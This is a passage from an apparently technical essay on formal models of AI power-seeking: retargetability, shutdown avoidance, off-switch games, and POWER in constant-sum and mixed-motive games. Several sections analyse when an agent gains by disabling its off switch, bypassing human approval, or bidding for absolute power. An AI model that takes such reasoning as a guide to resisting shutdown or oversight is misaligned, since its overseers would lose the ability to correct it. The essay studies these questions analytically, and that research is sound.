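The general theorem of Turner and Tadepalli is a more promising starting point, because it is about decision procedures and doesn't assume an MDP. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that the outcome falls in the set X when the agent's settings are θ. Suppose one particular shuffle turns every θ that makes the smaller of two sets more likely into one that makes the larger more likely. Then the larger set is more likely under at least half of the shuffles that aren't ties. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be alone, so we can let f describe the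 outcome after everyone has acted.

When Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to particular kinds of agent, they assume that the available options stay the same as the goal changes. They cover agents that choose the best option, the worst option, or any option above some threshold, as well as Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose at random but favour better options. In each case, the reshufflings in the proof must map the set of options onto itself. A locksmith who reacts to the goal violates the assumption of fixed options, so we have to check f directly.

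The self-interested locksmith passes the test. Let A be the door she likes best, and swap the rewards of L and A. There are two kinds of goal that favour Left to begin with:

- L has the highest reward. After the swap A has the highest reward, and the locksmith has no reason to lock it.
- L has the second-highest reward, and the locksmith has locked the one door that beats it. After the swap L is third or fourth, and whichever of the agent's two favourite doors she lets it use is better than L.

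So the swap always produces a goal that favours Right, and the theorem applies even though she responds to the agent's goal.

The hostile locksmith fails the test. Whichever door we choose for the swap, some goals rank L first and that door second. The swap makes that door the best one, so the locksmith locks it and Left is still the better branch. Right still wins in exactly half of the shuffles, so the theorem's conclusion holds although its premise doesn't. If the second agent instead picks the agent's worst door, Right wins in only 6 of 24 shuffles and the conclusion also fails. Unlike the self-interested locksmith, who always has one door that she is glad for the agent to use, an agent whose only goal is to thwart the first has no such door.

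For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. With several learners, the process takes everyone's reward functions and produces everyone's policies. To apply the theorem to one learner, a researcher would hold the others' reward functions and learning algorithms fixed and let f include the randomness in everyone's training. She would then need a reshuffling of that agent's rewards that moves it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one after the others have also trained against its new goal. The reshuffling would have to work for every reward function that had led to the smaller set. To show that n times as many reward functions favour the larger set, she would need n such reshufflings that never produce the same reward function twice.

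Rivals can block an agent's exploration, so that changing how much it values each outcome no longer changes what it learns to do. Turner and Tadepalli describe an algorithm playing *Montezuma's Revenge* that can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, and swapping their values sends it out to get the sword. If a second learner always reached the sword first, the original algorithm would find nothing extra by leaving, and would probably learn to stay for the key under either set of values.

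Conventions are another obstacle. Suppose one hunter in a stag hunt values a hare at 3 and his share of a stag at 1, so he always hunts hare. Swapping these values gives him the ordinary stag-hunt rewards, but if his partner has also learned to hunt hare, hunting hare is still his best response.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable because they are better at discovering which outcomes are available. With several learners, greater capability could make an agent more or less retargetable, because the others also get better at discovering what the agent wants and taking it first.

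### When a person holds the off switch

Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown treats shutdown as a final state and requires at least one other state in which the agent can remain forever. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. The MDPs behind this conclusion have no separate player who decides when to shut the agent down.

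Adding even a very simple operator can remove the result. Suppose the operator switches the agent off with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the agent does. Shutdown is then the only state in which the agent can remain forever. Every policy eventually ends there and has the same long-run average reward, so a fully far-sighted agent, which maximizes only that average, has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

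The operator may also have a goal of her own. In the environment with a shutdown state, Off, and three other final states, the agent requests one of the three, and the operator either allows it or switches the agent off. Her best response is to switch the agent off whenever she prefers Off to the requested state. This rule doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so the game again reduces to an MDP.

If the operator would allow k of the three states, then some allowed state beats Off for k/(k + 1) of the agent's goals. When her goal is unrelated to the agent's, k is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the average is

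(0 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 23/48

or about 48%. Without her it was 75%.

Suppose the agent can now disable the switch without penalty. For a quarter of goals, Off is the agent's favourite state, so disabling the switch gains it nothing. For the other three quarters, its favourite is another state, which the operator would have allowed half the time anyway. Disabling the switch therefore gets the agent something better in 3/8 of cases. If the operator can see the attempt and act first, though, the attempt only gets the agent switched off, and the agent does better by requesting something she will allow.

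These figures assume that the two goals are unrelated. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead models a robot that wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the human, and only she knows which. Acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 1/2, because she allows the action only when it is good. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 1/2 − e, which is still the best option as long as she is right more often than not. The robot keeps the switch working because her decision gives it information it lacks.

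The argument changes if the robot also knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting some of a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players get the payoff shown if the code runs, and 0 if it doesn't:

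| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which type of code it has. Her best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can do. So the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

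Garber and colleagues prove that when the human knows everything the AI knows, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI leaves every decision to her. When she doesn't, giving her more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer *less* often in optimal play.

People can also respond to a shutdown-avoiding agent by redesigning its environment before it acts. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three final states outside it, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in three quarters of shuffles of the rewards, so the argument for shutdown avoidance now implies that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay. Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see the nine states as much the same,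 but he points out that this reply gives up the method of counting states on which the original prediction rests.

His criticism is also relevant to the step from avoiding shutdown to harming others. He says Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for their conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. He cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In terms of the Left/Right example, a helpful porter is worth keeping if the agent can't open the doors by itself.

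### Can options still be ranked by power?

Tarsney compares options by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) they make available, rather than using MDPs. An option gives more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines four versions of "wider" and shows that each helps to predict what an agent with a random goal will choose. In the most demanding version, the more powerful option extends the range in every direction, and any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes is almost certain to take it.

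None of the four versions ranks every pair of options, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do the job. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four outcomes, they look like this:

- **Ruling out:** the agent eliminates one outcome of its choice, and the other three are equally likely.
- **Promoting:** the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each.

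An easily pleased agent, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth, values ruling out at 1 and promoting at 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, values ruling out at 1/3 and promoting at 1/2. So if we know only that every reshuffling of an agent's utilities is equally likely, we can't say which option it will probably choose. Any complete ranking of the two options, including one that calls them equal, would give the wrong prediction for some populations of agents.

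Unreliable partners create more pairs like this. Without the porter, Right ranks above Left because it offers three certain outcomes instead of one. With him, Left wins in 18 of 24 shuffles for the easily pleased agent whose rewards were 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, but Right wins in 18 of 24 for an agent with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The two branches can therefore no longer be ranked. This happens however rarely the porter errs, because we can always set the three high rewards so close together that the risk of getting 0 outweighs the difference between them.

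Tarsney thinks an agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome is nearly as good. He expects instrumental convergence to help relatively little with prediction in a world with many powerful agents, where no agent can hope to come close to absolute power and trying to gain it is risky.

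On his definition, even absolute power depends on how other people are disposed to act. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could determine the toppings by suggesting them. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once, but they would lose it if two of them insisted on different toppings.

Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail. A simple calculation shows how rivals affect this. Suppose a bid for absolute power succeeds with probability p, success gives the agent its best outcome, with utility 1, and failure gives it its worst, with utility 0. If staying out has utility s, bidding is better when p > s. If s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across possible goals, bidding is better for a fraction p of those goals. With four evenly matched contenders who all bid, p is 1/4, so bidding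 is better for only a quarter of possible goals.

That calculation assumes that an agent can keep s by staying out. Suppose instead that some rival will certainly take control if the agent doesn't, and will bring about an outcome worth r to the agent. If a failed bid leads to the same outcome, the agent gets r by staying out and p + (1 − p)r by bidding. Bidding is better for any p above 0, unless the rival's favourite outcome is also the agent's. So rivals can make an agent much less likely or much more likely to seek absolute power, depending on whether it can safely stay out of the contest.

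## Must one player's power come at another's expense in a constant-sum game?

One player's power does not always come at another's expense in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each keeps making mistakes and either would win easily by switching to perfect play. Stavrianos and Turner, who give this example, prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. Players can therefore gain or lose POWER together away from equilibrium, but between one equilibrium and another, a gain for one player has to be a loss for somebody else.

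### POWER in a Bayesian game

The theorem uses the definition of POWER for Bayesian games, where each player has a private type and everyone acts at once. Player i's reward is rᵢ(tᵢ, a), where tᵢ is i's own type and a is the list of everyone's actions. A strategy πᵢ gives a probability distribution over actions for each type the player might have. A player choosing an action has to average over what the others might be and do. The result is the player's interim expected utility:

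fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[rᵢ(tᵢ, a)]

E averages over the other players' types, given tᵢ, and over any random choices in their strategies. "Interim" means the stage when players know their own types but not each other's. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, distinguishes this stage from the one before anyone has a type and the one when everyone knows all the types.

In this notation, the formula for POWER becomes

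POWERᵢ(π) = E[max_aᵢ fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

Correlation between the players' types can raise a player's POWER. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, but a referee first tosses a coin in front of them to decide who wins if their pennies match. Each player's type is "wants a match" or "wants a mismatch", and the two types are always opposite. Suppose also that Bob plays heads when he wants a match and tails when he wants a mismatch. He plays heads half the time, as he would if he tossed his penny, but Ann can work out his type, and therefore his move, from her own type. She always wins by playing tails, because he plays tails when she wants a match and heads when she wants a mismatch. Her POWER is 1, whereas it would be 0 if he tossed his penny.

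In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy uses only actions with the highest interim expected utility for the type they have.

### The theorem and its proof

If the rewards always add up to c, then for every strategy profile π

Σᵢ POWERᵢ(π) ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when π is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares each player's best action with the strategy the player is actually using. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so for every type

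max_aᵢ fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ the average of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) when πᵢ picks the action

If we average both sides over types, the left side becomes player i's POWER and the right side becomes the reward that player i expects when everyone follows π. We then add up the inequalities for all the players. The rewards add up to c in every outcome, so the expected rewards also add up to c, which proves the inequality.

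The two totals are equal only if every inequality is an equality. This requires each player's strategy to do as well as the best action for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players, types and actions has such an equilibrium, so c is the minimum and not just a lower bound.

The same steps also give an exact formula. Let gᵢ(π) be the amount that player i would gain on average by switching to a best response while everyone else carries on as before. A player's POWER is their expected reward plus this possible gain, so

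Σᵢ POWERᵢ(π) = c + Σᵢ gᵢ(π)

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so each player's POWER equals their expected reward. Stavrianos, writing as midco, noted this in a later post.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum of the possible gains NashConv, and researchers use it to measure how far a strategy profile is from equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game c is 0, so total POWER equals NashConv. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls this number exploitability (some researchers halve it), notes that it is never negative and is 0 only at a Nash equilibrium, and cites work on it from as early as 2011. The inequality for two players with fixed goals was therefore standard before anyone connected it with POWER.

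### Why a mistake counts twice

Take matching pennies without the referee, so that Ann always wants a match. The rewards are again 1 and −1, so c = 0.

If both always play heads, Ann wins every round. Her POWER is 1, because she can't do better than win. Bob's POWER is also 1, because he would win every round by switching to tails. The sum is 2, although only Bob is making a mistake. His mistake adds to Ann's POWER because she profits from it, and to his own because he could correct it. Ann can't profit from the mistake in a round where Bob corrects it, but the formula is applied to each player separately, with the other's strategy held fixed.

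If both players toss their coins, neither can average more than 0 with any choice, so each has a POWER of 0 and the sum is at its minimum.

If Bob plays heads with probability q, Ann averages 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so her POWER is the larger of the two, |2q − 1|. Bob's POWER depends on Ann's strategy in the same way.

| Ann plays heads | Bob plays heads | Ann's expected reward | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Sum |
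|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Ann goes from 60% heads to 50%, Bob's POWER falls by 0.2 and hers stays the same. So even in a game of pure conflict, one player can lose POWER without the other gaining any. (Ann's expected reward falls too, from 0.12 to 0. She has become harder to exploit and stopped exploiting Bob.)

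### When POWER changes hands

The players' POWER has a fixed sum at equilibrium, but in a two-player game neither player can gain POWER there at the other's expense unless the game changes. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem implies that every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game gives a player the same expected reward. A change to the game can move POWER from one player to the other, as it did when Bob got to see Ann's coin before choosing.

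With three players, POWER can shift from one player to another while the rules stay the same. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails on a coin. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner gets 1 and the others get nothing. If all three match, each player gets 1/3. The rewards always add up to 1.

If all three players show heads, any one of them could take the whole prize by switching to tails. So each has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 3.

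If Bob alone shows tails, he gets the prize and nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Bob's POWER is 1 and the others have none. If Ann then switches to tails, Carol has the odd coin and gets the prize, which is also an equilibrium. Ann's switch moves all the POWER from Bob to Carol, while her own stays at 0.

This is the clearest kind of power scarcity, in which one player's gain is exactly another's loss. POWER misses Ann's control over who gets the prize, because she can't get it herself.

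### Does better play make POWER scarcer?

Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes increasingly scarce "as agents get smarter and take available opportunities." The sum of the players' POWER does reach its minimum when no player can improve, but it need not fall at every step toward that point.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Bob always plays rock. Ann starts by mixing the three options evenly, and then the two take turns switching to a best response:

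| Ann | Bob | Ann's expected reward | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes evenly | Rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ann's first switch, from even mixing to paper against Bob's constant rock, raises her reward from 0 to 1 and the sum of POWER from 1 to 2. The sum rises because Bob could not profit against even mixing but can beat paper with scissors. After that, they can keep countering each other's moves forever without reducing the sum. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses the same match-up to illustrate that equilibrium play is safe but not the best way to beat a weak opponent.

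In the comments on the post, Stavrianos explained the effect by saying that improving your actions doesn't change your own POWER but reduces your opponents'. The first part is right, but the second doesn't always hold, because Bob's POWER went up when Ann improved her play in the ordinary sense of scoring better.

His explanation works for two players if "improving" means something else. When the rewards add up to c, the best Bob can do against Ann's strategy is also the worst that can happen to Ann, so

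Bob's POWER = c − the least that Ann's strategy can earn her

Bob's POWER therefore falls exactly when Ann switches to a strategy with a better worst case. Mixing evenly guarantees her an average of 0, while she could lose 1 by always playing paper. A player can also do better by taking an opportunity, but only improving her worst case reliably reduces her opponent's POWER.

The same difference appears in learning algorithms. In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that in games with rock-paper-scissors cycles, a series of local improvements may produce no overall improvement. *GARIP* (2026) trained programs by self-play on four board games, then froze them and trained new opponents to beat them. With the simplest form of self-play, the new opponent's win rate stayed at 0.79 in Connect Four but fell from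 0.52 to 0.28 in another game as training went on. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, this win rate is a lower estimate of the opponent's POWER, because a better-trained opponent might win more often.

In small games, the sum of the possible gains, which in a constant-sum game is total POWER minus c, can be computed exactly. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) tracked this sum in a simplified three-player poker with one card each and a single round of betting. With a five-card deck, a standard poker algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation did very well for several hundred rounds of training and then got significantly worse. An algorithm that Ganzfried designed to reduce the sum lowered it almost without interruption, though more slowly at first. His best results came from running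 another standard method, fictitious play, for the first 1,000 rounds and then switching to his own, which brought the sum below 0.0001. Total POWER can get very close to its minimum, but whether it falls steadily depends on how the players learn.

Great skill doesn't guarantee low total POWER either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat the Go program KataGo in over 97% of games while it was running at superhuman strength. These attackers aren't good at Go in general and win by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Suppose two copies of KataGo play each other, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the attack works about as well with either colour, a player on either side could switch to it and win about 97% of the time. Total POWER, which can range from 1 to 2, is then at least 1.94, about as high as for the two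 beginners at chess. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including training against attackers repeatedly and changing the design of the network, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), however, examined nine real games and found that cycles like rock-paper-scissors shrink as skill approaches the Nash equilibrium. If so, an improvement late in learning is less likely to create a new weakness. The Go results suggest that this stage can lie well beyond the level of the best human players.

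### The argument over what the theorem means

Shimi was "a bit underwhelmed" by the theorem. To him, it seemed to formalize the obvious point that if you play better in a zero-sum game, the other players have less room to get what they want.

Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it, because he expected the players' POWER to add up to the same total whatever they did. Shimi then reread the proof and worked out that this expectation comes from mistaking POWER for a measure of whether a player will win. POWER measures how well the player could do if everything else stayed the same, and several players may each be able to do well by changing only their own strategy. Shimi said this made him a bit more excited about the idea, though he still thought that a definition and a single theorem needed a better case for why anyone should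 care.

Shimi had a point, since researchers had long been using exploitability. But the claim he found obvious is stronger than the theorem, and that claim is false in rock-paper-scissors if "playing better" means scoring better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, accepted that one player's better play makes things worse for the others, but worried that, by this definition, the players collectively have more POWER the worse they all play. This seemed to him close to saying that everyone would be better off if everyone played badly, which is false in a zero-sum game. He proposed a separate concept of "useful power," a player's share of the total.

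Turner thought this would be misleading, because it would make a varying total look constant. He saw no problem with total POWER falling as players got better and became less exploitable. He thought the ordinary intuition about power was wrong here, but Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded.

The exact formula resolves part of this disagreement. A player's POWER is their expected reward plus the reward they miss out on by not playing their best. The players' expected rewards always add up to c, so bad play leaves the total unchanged and only increases the amount they miss out on.

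But useful power doesn't solve the problem that Kokotajlo raised. Rock-paper-scissors can be scored as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so that the shares make sense. If Bob always plays rock and Ann mixes evenly among the three moves, her POWER is 1 and his is 1/2, which gives her two thirds of the total. If she switches to paper, both have a POWER of 1 and her share drops to a half, even though her expected score doubles. With the original scoring, the total at equilibrium is 0, so the shares aren't defined. A measure of how much of the prize each player can count on would have to be closer to the expected reward.

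### What the theorem leaves out

In the single-agent results, POWER is an average over many possible goals. The constant-sum condition limits how those goals can vary. In a two-player game, Bob's reward must be c minus Ann's in every outcome, so her goal determines his and the two can vary only together, as they did when the referee tossed a coin. If their types are independent, the goals can't vary at all, because changing Ann's goal without changing Bob's would change the sum. The theorem therefore covers players who want exactly opposite things, but not players whose goals are drawn independently.

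The result leaves more room for private *information*. In the Brown University notes, a player's reward may depend on everyone's types. In poker, for example, the types are the cards, and the better hand wins. The proof works for this version too, because interim expected utility already averages over the other players' types. POWER in poker is then an average over the hands a player might hold, and the goal is always to win chips.

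The theorem covers games in which all players act once, at the same time. We can apply it to chess or poker by treating a complete plan for the game as a single action, but this only gives the players' POWER at the start. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) similarly measures exploitability for whole policies in games with many steps. The single-agent results, by contrast, compare the POWER of different states an agent can move to.

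In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, if both players' strategies are best responses from every state, their expected future rewards add up to 0 at every state, so moving to a state where one player has more POWER leaves the other with less. If the players make mistakes, both can gain POWER. Suppose two chess players have memorised an opening perfectly but leave it for a position that neither understands. Each could now beat the other by playing perfectly from there, so both may have more POWER than before.

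If the rewards don't have a constant sum, most of the proof still works. Total POWER equals the players' total expected reward plus the sum of their possible gains. But the total reward can now vary, so no fixed minimum applies to every equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Total POWER is 6 in the first and 2 in the second, and each hunter has more POWER in the first. In a follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), Stavrianos treats the constant-sum theorem as one limiting case of a wider relationship between scarcity and how well the players' interests align. The result for the opposite limit, in which all players share one reward, was still a conjecture in his work with Turner.

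The theorem also doesn't show that agents seek POWER. In a game where everyone acts once, a player can't seek it, because POWERᵢ doesn't depend on player i's own strategy. A player can change only the other players' POWER, and one who just wants a high reward has no reason to care whether that rises or falls. For example, Ann was better off playing paper, even though it raised Bob's POWER.

Whether agents would seek power in richer settings is a separate and disputed question. Tarsney reads the sceptical papers by Gallow and Thorstad as finding that the claim that agents would seek power is unsupported, not that it is false. Turner has since become wary of one assumption behind this approach, that reward functions are an agent's goals. In a note above the copy of Stavrianos's text on his website, he warns that this is a misconception about how AI systems work. He now thinks reward shapes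 a system during training without necessarily giving it the goal of getting more reward.

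## What happens between pure conflict and shared goals?

Nobody has proved a general law about POWER for games between pure conflict and shared goals, and the simplest candidates are false. Stavrianos and Turner hoped that power scarcity, the tendency for one player's gain in POWER to come at another's expense, would depend on how similar the players' reward functions are. Constant-sum games, which their theorem covers, would be at one end of the scale and common-payoff games at the other. Stavrianos thought a law for the games in between would matter for AI because it would give a reason to expect a system with goals roughly unrelated to ours to compete with us for POWER.

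"Scarce" can mean that the players' total POWER is low, or that one player can gain only if another loses. In a constant-sum game, both are true at equilibrium. In other games, either can be true without the other.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of the players' best cases. A small game shows that this needs another assumption. Ann and Bob each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

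Each player can get at most 2, so the conjectured total is 4. But if both choose B, each has a POWER of only 1, because a player who switches alone gets 0. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

The conjecture holds if the players reach the best outcome. When everyone plays the jointly best profile, each player gets the best case, and no player's POWER can exceed that.

Another claim about shared goals needs no such assumption. At an equilibrium, each player's POWER equals their expected reward, which is the same for everyone in a common-payoff game. So moving from one equilibrium to another can't raise one player's POWER while lowering another's.

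Away from equilibrium, one player can gain POWER while the other loses it, even when both want exactly the same thing. If Ann chooses A and Bob chooses B, both get 0. Ann could get 1 by switching alone and Bob could get 2, so those are their POWER values. If they both switch, both still get 0, but Ann's POWER rises to 2 and Bob's falls to 1.

### What one player could gain alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

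| Ann | Bob | Payoffs | POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

When both players cooperate, each has a POWER of 5, because either could get 5 by defecting alone. When both defect, each has a POWER of only 1, because neither gains by changing alone, even though they would each get 3 by changing together. POWER measures what a player could get by moving alone, so the total of 10 when both cooperate isn't an amount the two could have together, since no outcome gives the pair more than 6.

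Ann's choice also fixes Bob's POWER, at 5 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. As the players take the gains available from defecting, their total POWER falls from 10 to 6 to 2. This fits Stavrianos and Turner's expectation that POWER becomes scarcer as agents take their opportunities. But neither player ends up with the POWER that the other lost, and both have 4 less than when they started.

### From opposed goals to shared ones

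We can move between pure conflict and shared goals within a single game by changing how much the players care about each other's payoffs. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) models influence this way, with players who may want to help or harm one another. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once a player puts more than 1/6 of the weight on the other's payoff.

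The same method works for the game above, with each player putting weight c on the other's payoff and 1 − |c| on their own. At c = −1/2 the game is zero-sum, at c = 0 it is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and at c = 1/2 the players have identical payoffs. The table lists the equilibria in which neither player randomises, with POWER calculated from the weighted payoffs.

| Weight on the other's payoff | What happens at equilibrium | POWER | Total |
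|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Both defect | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | One defects, the other cooperates | 3.5 and 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

Suppose each player puts a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff and 0.7 on their own. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and gives the other 4, which is worth it because 0.3 × 4 is more than 0.7 × 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 while the other loses 3, which is also worth it because 0.7 × 2 is more than 0.3 × 3. So each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and there are two equilibria, each with a different player defecting. This holds for any weight on the other's payoff between 1/5 and 2/5.

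In this game the total rises as the goals become more alike, as Stavrianos and Turner hoped. But making the players care somewhat more about each other also creates a conflict over who has the POWER, which appears only in the middle of the range. With a weight of 0, there is only one equilibrium, so the players have nothing to compete over in this sense. At 0.3 there are two, and when play moves from one to the other, one player gains 2 and the other loses 2.

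### Can a single number measure alignment?

A general law would need a measure of how well the players' interests align. In *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, Stavrianos looked for one that would be highest in common-payoff games and lowest in constant-sum games.

He began with two simple candidates, the sum and the covariance of the players' rewards. The sum is constant in a constant-sum game and rises with the number of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. The covariance is positive when the rewards tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, so it is never positive in a zero-sum game. But if each player always takes the same action, their rewards never vary and the covariance is 0, whatever their interests are.

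He then turned to what he called the Coordination and Alignment Inequalities. With uᵢ(a) for player i's reward when the players take the actions a, they are

Σᵢ uᵢ(a) ≤ max_a Σᵢ uᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ max_a uᵢ(a)

The left side is the total reward the players actually get, the middle is the largest total they could get, and the right side is the total they would get if everyone could have their own favourite outcome at once. For mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma above, the three numbers are 2, 6 and 10. The left-hand inequality, the Coordination Inequality, is an equality for every outcome only in constant-sum games. The right-hand one, the Alignment Inequality, is an equality in any game where one outcome is everybody's favourite, including every common-payoff game.

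Stavrianos used the gap in the Alignment Inequality to define his metric:

α = max_a Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ max_a uᵢ(a)

The measure is never positive, and a score of 0 means the players are as aligned as possible. He tried it on two games. Matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, scores 0 − 2 = −2. A milder prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gains the defector 1 and loses the other player 2, scores 4 − 6 = −2. He attributed the equal scores to his arbitrary choice of payoffs.

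Other games can have the same score too. The next table compares α with the correlation between the players' payoffs, counting all outcomes equally. It includes the stag hunt and Chicken from earlier and two new games:

- In a dangerous stag hunt, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −10 and the one who hunts hare gets 2. The other payoffs stay the same.
- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 for lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but moves 2 dollars from the higher claimant to the lower one.

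| Game | Correlation | α | POWER at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Milder prisoner's dilemma | −0.8 | −2 | 1 and 1 |
| Chicken | 0.95 | −2 | 1 and −1, or −1 and 1 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.99 | −2 | 2 and 2 |
| Stag hunt | 0.79 | 0 | 3 and 3, or 1 and 1 |
| Dangerous stag hunt | −0.31 | 0 | 3 and 3, or 1 and 1 |

(For Chicken and the stag hunts, the table leaves out equilibria in which the players randomise.)

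The correlation is a poor indicator of scarcity. It is high in Chicken because a crash is terrible for both drivers, but moving from one equilibrium to the other gives one driver exactly what the other loses. In the dangerous stag hunt, the correlation is negative even though both hunters have more POWER at the better equilibrium.

The metric α is hard to compare across games because doubling every payoff doubles it. A value of −2 means a lot in matching pennies but very little in a game where claims go up to 100. Stavrianos also points out that adding one implausible but hugely valuable outcome, like a lottery win, can change α drastically.

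Still, α limits how much players can gain by moving alone from the best joint outcome, the one with the highest total reward. In any game, total POWER is at least the total expected reward and at most the sum of the players' best cases, so the players' gains from moving alone at that outcome add up to at most −α. In the prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 5, α is −4, and each player could gain 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation. When α is 0, nobody can gain, so the best joint outcome is an equilibrium. Players may still fail to reach it, like the hunters who settle for hares.

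Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who delegate to AI agents, and prove results about welfare that bear on both points. They rescale each player's payoffs to a common size and define collective alignment, CA, by how close each player's goal is to the group's total welfare. It equals 1 only if all players have the same preferences. They then show that

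−α/n ≤ (K Σᵢ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA)

where n is the number of players, mᵢ is the strength of player i's preferences, and K depends on how we measure the distance between goals. So if the players' goals are nearly the same, the gap in the Alignment Inequality is small.

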